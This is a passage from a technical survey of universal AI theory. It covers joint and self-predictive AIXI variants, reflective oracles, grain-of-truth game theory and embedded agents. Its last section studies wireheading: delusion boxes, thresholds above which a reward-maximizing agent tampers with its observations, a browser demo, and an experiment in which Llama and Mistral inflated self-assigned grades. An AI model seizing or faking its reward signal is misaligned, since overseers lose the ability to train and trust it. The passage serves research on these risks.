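Each time the procedure adds a bit, it gives up more than $2^{-n}$ of the total weight, so it adds fewer than $2^n$ bits and then waits forever. Each possible next bit then has weight at most $2^{-n}$. The string has much more weight, because a short program containing $n$ can print it by running the same procedure. With $n = 20$, and ignoring constants, the string has weight at least $2^{-9}$ and its two continuations together have at most $2^{-19}$, so about 99.9% of the string's weight is on programs that never print another bit. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings, with $n$ growing fast enough, and write every bit twice. In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, the first copy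 is the action and the second is the percept.

If we interpret missing probability as the chance of death, joint AIXI would repeatedly overestimate its chance of dying before the next percept, but it would not come to believe that the environment returns the wrong bit.

### Would the agent ever choose those actions?

No program can produce a harmful action sequence of this kind. If one could, a slightly longer program would produce the whole history by writing each action twice. That program would have a fixed positive weight in the joint mixture, so Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee good predictions. A program can't carry out the construction above, because it would have to detect when the wait in step 2 has become permanent before starting the next string, and no general method can do that. Coin flips would produce a harmful sequence only with probability zero.

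This doesn't rule out the problem for joint AIXI, because its choices come from a process outside its own hypothesis class. But Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. In the copying environment, the best policy is always to choose 1. An agent that did so would produce an endless sequence of ones, which the joint mixture predicts well.

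The theorem does rule out a general guarantee of the kind AIXI has. A mixture dominates another if it always assigns at least some fixed fraction of the other's probability, and AIXI's mixture dominates every environment in its class. Joint AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's, and Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's doesn't dominate Joint AIXI's either. They also describe a mixture that dominates both. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging, after which only percepts change the weights. They suggest that this mixture gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but that both are judged by causal standards.

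### What normalizing restores

Because the problem comes from the missing probability, one remedy is Solomonoff's normalization, which scales up the percepts' probabilities so that they sum to one. If the mixture gives 0.02 to the true percept and 0.0001 to the false one, normalization raises the true percept's probability to about 0.995.

With this change, the joint model learns deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter show that the probability it assigns to the true percept approaches 1 whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the environment keeps producing percepts.

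The proof works because a computer can check when a program first predicts a wrong percept. Each program that makes a mistake therefore determines one finite string, which ends at its first mistake. As the history grows, the prior weight of any one such string becomes negligible compared with the weight of all possible continuations of the history. Lattimore and colleagues took this fact from an unpublished proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public version of that proof, so they proved convergence in a different way, for patterns that a program can check.

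The proof also shows how fast the model learns. The sum of the squared errors on the copied bits is always finite, but the sum of the errors themselves can be infinite. AIXI's way of conditioning on actions keeps this sum finite. For a deterministic rule of $k$ bits, the errors add up to at most about $0.69k$ plus a constant, even without normalization.

An infinite sum matters for long-range predictions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine a person who receives a meaningless message from a black box every day. This person could become sure that the sun will one day fail to rise, even though the probability that it fails tomorrow shrinks toward zero. Joint AIXI's own actions could have the same effect as the messages. Here too, the harmful sequences are incomputable, and any computable random process produces them with probability zero.

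The question is still open for random environments. Suppose pressing a button gives 1 point of reward half the time. AIXI's mixture learns this along whatever history the agent produces, but nobody has proved that the normalized joint model does so for every sequence of actions. The existing proof depends on detecting a wrong percept, and neither result of pressing the button is wrong. Lattimore and colleagues listed the problem as open in 2011, and Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to random environments. In their view, these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to build a separate mixture for environments.

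### Separate beliefs about self and world

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), keep that mixture and add a second one for the agent's own policy. Their agent, Self-AIXI, updates its weights $w_\nu$ over environments on percepts and its weights $\omega_\pi$ over policies on its actions. It then chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_\pi \omega_\pi\sum_\nu w_\nu\, Q^\pi_\nu(h,a),$$

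where $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ is the expected future reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and policy $\pi$ makes all later choices in environment $\nu$. Because the two sets of weights are separate, an action is no evidence about the environment.

Unlike AIXI's formula, Self-AIXI's maximizes only over the current action and uses the agent's predictions of its own behavior for later ones. Each action it chooses is at least as good as the average behavior it predicted, and the self-model then learns from that choice. As the self-model gets better at predicting good behavior, the agent assigns higher value to actions that depend on that behavior, so its policy can improve without searching through whole plans.

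Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of how learning can replace planning. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar by training a network to predict the moves a search would find. In small experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. Catt and colleagues also see a safety advantage because people could inspect the agent's model of its own behavior separately from its model of the world, but they add that this advantage disappears if the self-model is a black box.

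Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own. They give no example of such a class, though Wyeth points out that reflective oracles can supply one. The second, called being sensible off-policy, concerns actions that the agent avoids.

### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the second assumption with an example he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island would like to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 9 points, reaching the other island 10, and drowning 0.

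| How the agent evaluates jumping | Value of jumping | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the whole sequence, so it counts on swimming | 10 | jump |
| Looks one step ahead and gives itself a 5% chance of sinking | 9.5 | jump |
| Looks one step ahead and gives itself a 50% chance of sinking | 5 | stay |

The agent in the last row would swim if it jumped, because in the water it would compare 10 points with 0. But it never jumps, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model. AIXI can also avoid a good option forever because it suspects a trap, but here the suspected trap is the agent's own later choice.

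The off-policy assumption excludes such cases. Roughly, it limits how much further the agent's policy can fall short of the best possible policy after an action the agent avoids than after the actions it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected shortfall after the avoided action can be at most about 11% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies this assumption except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it practically assumes the conclusion, because it amounts to knowing that the agent would do well after actions it has never tried.

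Kim and Lee have since proved that Self-AIXI eventually comes within a margin of the optimum without this assumption, if a grain of truth condition holds. They adapted their techniques for AIQI, whose guarantee depends on occasional random actions. A random jump would give the swimmer the evidence it lacks, but a random action in the water could drown it.

### Planning when control may fail

Planning the whole sequence would solve the swimmer's problem, but it fails when the agent can't rely on its later choices. For example, the radioactive room corrupts the cleanup robot's actions, so it drops half the barrels it tries to lift. A one-step planner can learn this and stay in the corridor if its history records the actions it carried out.

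A whole-sequence planner goes in because it assumes that it will lift every barrel. Joint AIXI has the same problem. Its hypotheses may predict that it will drop barrels, but its plan takes a maximum over actions at each later step, which replaces the prediction with the best available action.

One-step planning protects the robot only before it enters the room. Once inside, the robot still assumes that it controls its current action, so it values an attempt to lift a barrel as if the attempt were certain to succeed. Wyeth gives a more extreme case where the world always swaps two actions. A one-step planner that wants the first action selects it and gets the second. Hardened AIXI, which learns from the actions it chose, could learn to select the second action to get the first.

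Wyeth sees an inherent tradeoff, because the same planning rule has to serve both the swimmer, who is wrong to doubt their later choices, and the robot, which is right to doubt its own. He prefers one-step planning with joint beliefs, using a reflective oracle so that the agent can learn to predict itself. For cases like the swimmer's, he proposed giving the agent a strong prior belief that it will keep following its own decision rule. He tried to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken because the agent can undervalue actions it never takes.

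A variation on sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the swimmer has one chance to jump. It is 99% sure that it will follow its own rule, and assigns a 1% chance to a fault that would make it jump and sink. If its rule is to stay, only the fault would make it jump, so it expects to drown if it jumps and judges staying to be the right choice. If its rule is to jump and swim, a jump is almost no evidence of a fault, so jumping is worth about 9.9 points, which beats staying. Both rules are consistent with the swimmer's beliefs about itself, and making the fault less likely doesn't rule out staying, the worse of the two. Wyeth doubts that his theorem is true as stated, though he thinks a specially chosen reflective oracle might repair it.

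## Models of the world that include the agent itself

An agent can learn to predict its own behavior only if at least one of its hypotheses matches that behavior. None of AIXI's hypotheses can, because AIXI's choices depend on sums over all the worlds it considers, which makes AIXI harder to compute than any of those worlds. Wyeth and Hutter note that its exact choices may not even be limit-computable. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI's learning guarantees don't apply to it.

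A more powerful computer wouldn't solve the problem. With a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, the agent could calculate the universal prior's forecasts. But other agents might have halting oracles too, and a halting oracle can't answer questions about programs that use one. The agent would need a stronger oracle to consider those programs, but other agents might have that oracle as well. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same problem arises for every oracle whose answers are deterministic.

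### Two programs that predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ, so each player wants to do the opposite of what the other predicts.

Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first program chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But the first program predicts tails and so chooses tails, which contradicts its choice of heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so the two programs can't both predict each other correctly. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither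 ever makes a choice.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. In Matching Pennies, if both players choose heads with probability ½, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. However, game theory starts from a list of players and treats them as a special kind of object. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players, like rocks or clouds, to be ordinary parts of a world that runs on computable laws.

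### How a reflective oracle answers

Their solution is a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ (usually the history so far) and a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. For a program that always produces an output, the oracle follows three rules:

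1. If the probability is greater than $p$, it answers yes.
2. If the probability is less than $p$, it answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule removes the contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so the program would never output 1. If $1-q$ were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, so the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $q = ½$. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

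Some programs may never produce an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle then treats the probability of a 1 as some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.7. It divides the missing probability between the two outputs, which turns every semimeasure into a probability distribution. An agent that uses these distributions as its hypotheses never expects its percepts to stop, though it can still expect a future in which the reward is always 0.

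A program can find the probability that $T$ produces a given output by querying the oracle with a threshold of ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to less than a thousandth. Because the program never has to simulate $T$, two programs can each query the oracle about the other without an infinite regress.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. If their expected values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

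$$\frac{V_A - V_B + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than ½. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action A. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

In Matching Pennies, this rule forces both players to choose heads with probability ½. If the second player favored heads even slightly, the first would always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in every such game, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle.

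Their proof that reflective oracles exist relies on a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to build one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a construction. It lists all queries and tries approximate answers to the first $k$ of them. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps each to check whether their outputs contradict the answers. If the answers pass, the search adds another query and increases the precision. If no extension passes, it backtracks. Every answer eventually settles, so this oracle is limit-computable. It can't serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers hide too much information.

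### A class that contains its own best predictor

A fixed reflective oracle defines the class of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. This class contains every computable environment and a universal mixture over its own members.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the proof. To forecast the next symbol, a mixture divides the probability of the extended history by the probability of the history so far. With a universal prior, a program can approximate both probabilities only from below. The quotient can fall as the estimate of the denominator rises, so the quotient has no reliable approximation from below. The proof avoids this problem by using a program that has access to its own source code. The program uses the oracle to find the probability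 it has itself assigned to the history so far, and divides by that.

The resulting predictor dominates every member of the class, meaning that it gives any sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. For a member with a $K$-bit description, that fraction is about $2^{-K}$. Computing the policy that maximizes expected reward under this predictor requires only the same oracle, because the oracle can settle ties between actions. Researchers at MIRI used these tools to define reflective AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses include worlds containing other agents exactly like it.

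Reflective AIXI meets the "grain of truth" condition, which requires each player to give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993. They proved that players who meet it end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they play the same game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. It was difficult to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

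Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Within a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some round $t$, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's $t$, the best response is another strategy of this type. Leike and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if the class also includes tit for tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move.

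Several theorems had suggested that no rich class could work. One, by John Nachbar, assumes roughly that for every randomizing strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomizing strategy would pick with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it contains a randomizing strategy that no deterministic member can follow in this way. Another theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, adds a small random amount to each payoff, so that two actions almost never have exactly equal values and rational players have no reason to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to payoffs. The oracle can also make the values of two actions exactly equal through the way it completes programs that never halt.

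Reflective AIXI can therefore learn to predict agents as capable as itself, but it can still behave badly, because a prior that contains a grain of truth can also be dogmatic. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules, each with a dogmatic prior built around a fixed routine. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time, although it could win two thirds of the time by always playing tails. Both agents predict their rewards correctly, but neither ever changes its routine.

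Kalai and Lehrer's result shows that players who all know the rules of a repeated game approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove that players who don't know the rules still come close to an equilibrium in every computable game if they use Thompson sampling, because it explores enough. This holds even if the players start out unaware that other players exist. The players may still be wrong about what would happen in situations they never reach.

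### Learning only part of a pattern

The same closure property helps an agent that predicts its own actions. If an adversary chooses the actions, Joint AIXI, which uses the ordinary universal prior, can fail to learn that each percept copies the action before it. Kusum proves that the universal predictor with a reflective oracle learns such patterns no matter what process generates the rest of the sequence.

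Kusum's theorem concerns incomplete models, which restrict some features of a sequence and leave others open. For each history, a model gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. If every second bit copies the bit before it, the limits at those positions are both 1 or both 0. At all other positions, they are 0 and 1, which rules out nothing. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the predictor's forecast at time $t$ and the permitted range. If the true process respects the limits, then

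$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,(K + C),$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the limits, and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 100 bits, the predictor is expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times in an infinite future.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself, which makes the same forecasts but moves any outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. A program can compute this version from the predictor's forecasts, so this version also belongs to the reflective class, and the predictor dominates it. Suppose the predictor gave the right value of each copied bit a probability of only 0.9. The corrected version would give it probability 1 and gain a factor of about 1.11 each time. If the correction takes 20 bits to describe, including the constant, dominance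 limits the total gain to a factor of about a million. The corrected version would exceed this limit after 132 copied bits, so the predictor must improve before then. The argument fails for the ordinary prior, because a hypothesis built from that prior's forecasts may lie outside the prior's class.

| | Ordinary prior | Ordinary prior, normalized | Reflective predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bits | can fail | learns | learns |
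| Rules that fix only probabilities | can fail | unknown | learns |
| Known limit on total squared error | none | exponential in the length of the rule's program | proportional to that length, plus a constant |

The exponential limit in the middle column comes from Bauwens and Kuznetsov. The difference is large even for short rules, since a limit that doubles with every bit grows about a millionfold over 20 bits. The unknown entry is the open problem of Lattimore and colleagues. Kusum solves it for the reflective predictor but not for the ordinary one.

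An environment is an incomplete model of the joint sequence of actions and percepts, because it gives probabilities for percepts but not for actions. Kusum's theorem therefore implies that an agent with reflective joint beliefs learns to predict the percepts of any computable environment along the history that actually occurs, even if an adversary chooses the agent's actions.

Kusum also shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts of about 70%, those events happen about 70% of the time in the long run. The proof again uses a rival hypothesis, which assigns a higher or lower probability than the predictor whenever the forecast is near 70%. If the forecasts were persistently too low or too high, the ratio of the rival's probability for the observed sequence to the predictor's would grow without limit, which dominance rules out.

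### Self-reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI still treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. Wyeth proposes an agent that predicts them as well, self-reflective AIXI. Let $\xi$ be the universal mixture over joint sequences of actions and percepts, built with a reflective oracle. After history $h$, the agent chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h a\Big],$$

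where $\gamma_i$ is the discount on reward $r_i$. Like Self-AIXI, the agent plans only one step ahead, and like joint AIXI, it counts its current action as evidence about the world. Because the agent's own decision rule belongs to the hypothesis class, the usual theorems guarantee that its predictions improve along its actual history.

For such an agent, it makes little difference whether it starts with joint beliefs or with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Wyeth shows that the two mixtures assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. A program with the oracle can combine models of the agent and the environment into one joint model, and it can also split a joint model into those two parts. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore approximately learn that it is part of the world, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that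 it isn't.

The agent can also cope with some corruption of its actions. Suppose there is a small probability that interference replaces the chosen action with a different one, picked uniformly at random. Choosing the best action still gives the best chance of performing it, and the agent can learn how often its later actions will be replaced. If interference completely determines the action, the agent's choice doesn't matter.

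Wyeth's main theorem about self-reflective AIXI said that the agent acts almost optimally if it has enough trust in its own decision rule, but he has marked that theorem as broken. The agent therefore has a guarantee for its predictions but no proof that it acts well.

### Google's embedded agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a team at Google, develops a similar agent for worlds with many learners. Learning from past rewards works poorly there because the other agents change as they learn. An agent needs to predict these changes, so the paper's joint hypotheses, or universes, also describe how each agent learns.

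The first part of the theory derives how agents behave under the assumption of a grain of truth. The second uses reflective oracles to construct a universal agent that meets this assumption. The agent's hypothesis class includes all computable universes, with more weight on simpler ones. Given a grain of truth, each agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the future doesn't resemble the past.

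The agents' behavior also converges to a state called a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. An agent can believe, for example, that if it acted differently, similar agents would probably act differently too. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player takes the others' strategies as fixed when considering a change to its own.

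### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The difference is clearest when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose the agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If the agent treats the twin's choice as fixed, defecting earns it 2 more points if the twin cooperates and 1 more if the twin defects. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, and two causal agents get 1 point each. A reflective oracle doesn't change this by itself. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues have one, but they reason causally and would defect.

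An evidential agent asks what its own choice suggests about the twin. Let $p$ be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3p + 0\,(1-p) = 3p, \qquad \text{defect: } 1\cdot p + 5\,(1-p) = 5 - 4p.$$

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when $3p > 5 - 4p$, that is, when $p$ is greater than $5/7$, or about 71%.

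| Chance of the same choice | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

An agent that is sure it faces an exact copy therefore cooperates, and both copies get 3 points. The Google team considers this rational, since the copy really will make the same decision. A causal decision theorist would reply that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so each gets at least one point less by cooperating than it would by defecting, whatever the other does.

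An agent that is less sure needs some reason to believe that $p$ is high. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that the universal prior provides part of that reason. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents of the same complexity, because the description can reuse one agent's program for the other. The paper proves that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

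The information may be too weak to produce cooperation. Suppose the agent's program takes 1000 bits to describe, and placing a second copy in the world takes 20 more. A world with a copy then takes about 1020 bits, and a world with a particular unrelated agent takes 2000. The copy is far more probable than any single unrelated agent, but there may be up to $2^{1000}$ unrelated agents, and together they could outweigh the copy by $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. If an unrelated agent's choices match the agent's half the time, the agent would need to see about 20 matching choices to bring the odds to even.

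Convergence doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Suppose two copies play many rounds, and each believes that if it cooperated, there would be only a 20% chance of the other cooperating too. Cooperating would then be worth 0.6 points in the next round, less than the 1 point each gets when both defect. If neither expects cooperation to improve later rounds, both keep defecting. Each predicts the other perfectly, but neither tests its 20% estimate because neither ever cooperates. Their behavior is a subjective embedded equilibrium, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

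### What the oracle leaves open

Like AIXI, all of these agents have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as reflective AIXI's main limitation, and think it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly uses its new abilities to make itself more capable. An agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to want a faster processor or a better algorithm, so the theory can't predict when a real system would seek them.

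The theory also depends on which oracle the agents use. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both get 1 point if they choose the same side. There are three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both choose at random. Each comes from a different reflective oracle, and the definition of a reflective oracle gives no reason to prefer one. The oracle also affects which worlds the agent can consider. If a program never produces an output, the oracle can complete it in any way, so every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, though only some of these oracles are limit-computable.

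The proofs also require all agents to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts only itself can reasonably use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and the world. Wyeth suspects that one would want a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle for games between copies, but he hasn't studied what it would do.

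Wyeth still considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. He suggests using them to study cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to help a person while learning what that person wants. The model would treat the person and the machine as equally powerful, so it would leave out cases where the machine is much more capable than the person.

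## What an agent does when it can control its own inputs

AIXI maximizes the rewards that reach it, so if it finds a way to produce those rewards itself, it has no reason to keep earning them by doing what its designers wanted, even if it predicts the world perfectly. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments on rats. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts how James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into rats' brains in 1954 and gave the rats a lever that sent a current through the wire. In later experiments, rats with a wire in the brain's reward center chose the lever over food, to the point of starvation.

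According to a LessWrong wiki entry, Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument about AIXI. He expected AIXI to find ways to control its reward channel, so that its users could no longer train it through that channel. Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and asked which kinds of agent would behave this way.

### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, where the agent's task is, and a box that sits between this environment and the agent. Each action then has two parts:

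$$a_t = \langle d_t,\ a^e_t\rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The inner environment receives $a^e_t$, such as a limb movement, and returns the observation $o^e_t$, which here includes the reward. The box then runs the agent's program $d_t$ on this observation and passes the result $o_t$ to the agent. At the start, the program leaves the observation unchanged.

Suppose a robot gets more reward the more clear floor its camera sees. It can use $a^e_t$ to pick things up. It can also tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, which corresponds to choosing a different $d_t$. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a simpler example, in which the agent alters its reward sensor so that it always reads 1.

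The box and the inner environment together receive an action and return a percept, so they form an ordinary environment in AIXI's framework. If the inner environment is computable, so is the combination, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains it. The agent is still outside the world, and nothing in the world can change its program.

The agent therefore has an incentive to use the box even if its model is accurate, and a better model only makes it more certain that the box will work. The anvil problem arises because AIXI may have false expectations about its hardware, but the robot with the photograph can know that the floor is still dirty. Its formula adds up the rewards it receives and has no term for the state of the floor.

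### When the reward seeker uses the box

Ring and Orseau derive a probability above which an agent that maximizes reward must use the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that a box exists, and $r$ the average reward it would get without using one.

- If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, it gets 1 in every cycle if the box exists, and at least 0 if it doesn't. Its average reward is at least $P$.
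- If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't. Its average reward is at most $P r + (1-P)$.

Using the box is certainly better once the lowest value of using it exceeds the highest value of leaving it alone:

$$P > P r + 1 - P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.6 without the box will use it once $P$ exceeds $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. The threshold stays below 1 as long as the average reward without the box is below the maximum, so an agent that is sure enough of the box always uses it.

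The threshold rises with $r$, but increasing the reward for working may not prevent the agent from using the box, because the agent may start using it far below the threshold. The derivation assumes the case least favorable to the box, in which, if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing forever while working earns the maximum. Suppose the agent plans 100 cycles ahead, averages 0.6 per cycle by working, and needs only one cycle to find out whether the box works. If it doesn't, the agent loses that cycle's reward and goes back to work. Trying the box is then worth $100P + 59.4\,(1-P)$, compared with 60 for working, so the agent tries it once $P$ exceeds about 1.5%.

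The bound also assumes that the agent has come to believe in the box. At first the agent doesn't know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to make $P$ as high as the argument requires, but AIXI sometimes stops exploring early, so it might never discover the box.

Changing the prior doesn't remove the incentive. Hibbard observes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments hold for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, not just AIXI's. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is useful, wouldn't keep the agent from using the box either.

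*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof that an agent that already knows its environment earns the most reward by manipulating its reward signal forever. The proof assumes that one manipulating action always produces the maximum reward of 1, whatever the state of the world, and that actions aimed at the task produce at most some lower amount $r_{\text{task}}$ on average. Doing the task even once, and manipulating from then on, loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. This is true for every discount factor below 1, so making the agent more or less patient doesn't help. The proof also requires the manipulating action to be available at all times and to carry no risk.

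### The incentive in two experiments

Aslanides built a wireheading demonstration into AIXIjs, his software for running approximations of AIXI in a web browser. The agent moves through one of the usual grid mazes, where it loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall, and can get 100 points from a dispenser. One additional tile lets the agent modify its sensors. After it steps there, every percept contains a reward equal to the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about $10^{16}$.

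The agent can plan six steps ahead. It first searches the maze for the dispenser as usual, but as soon as the special tile is within six steps, it gives up the search and goes straight to the tile. Aslanides writes that from then on "every action is bliss," so the agent has no reason to choose one action over another.

The demonstration illustrates the incentive but doesn't test whether an agent would discover it. The agent headed for the tile before ever standing on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The incentive is also much larger than in Ring and Orseau's argument, where the box can only raise the reward to the top of its normal range. The dispenser gives at most 600 points in six cycles, so a one in ten trillion chance of receiving $10^{16}$ points would outweigh that.

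Africa and Ting looked for the same effect in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, because developers increasingly use models' assessments of their own work in training. They trained the models for 500 rounds to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, the model still graded its answer, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

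When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade set its reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward, and still about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on it. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward added the rest. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can do the task and manipulate the reward signal at the same time.

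These models didn't have to find a delusion box or plan to use one, because one of their two outputs was the reward itself. Training made them output high grades more often. The experiment shows that this kind of training can favor controlling the reward signal over doing the task, but it gives little evidence of whether a model would seek such control elsewhere.

### Agents that seek a goal or correct predictions

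An agent can fake more than its reward. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future. In the table, $\rho(h)$ is the prior probability of the history $h$, the sum of the prior weights of all the programs that fit $h$.

| What the agent seeks | Utility | Which future cycles count | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | the reward it receives | the next $m$, equally | sets the reward to 1 |
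| A goal | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | all, with half as much weight for each further cycle | shows itself the goal |
| Correct prediction | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | the next $m$, equally | shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge | $-\rho(h)$ | only the one $m$ cycles ahead | does not use it consistently |

Each cycle of delay halves the value of success for the goal seeker. Suppose its goal is to see an open safe. Opening the safe takes 10 cycles, while a convincing sequence of false images takes 3. Using the box is worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-3}$, and opening the safe is worth at most $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. If faking the images took as long as opening the safe, the threshold would be 1 and this argument would give the agent no reason to cheat. The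 goal seeker is vulnerable because its goal refers only to observations, so a picture of an open safe satisfies it as well as an open safe does.

The prediction seeker uses the box to make its world simpler. The length of the description it has to learn limits its errors. It might make 20 errors before it is confident that its world contains some kind of box, but 1000 before it has learned how the rest of that world works. Once more than half the remaining weight is on worlds with a box, the agent can program the box to show the same image forever and predict it correctly every time. In a deterministic world, the box saves the agent at most those 1000 or so errors, however long it lives. An agent that had already learned such a world perfectly would gain nothing from the box.

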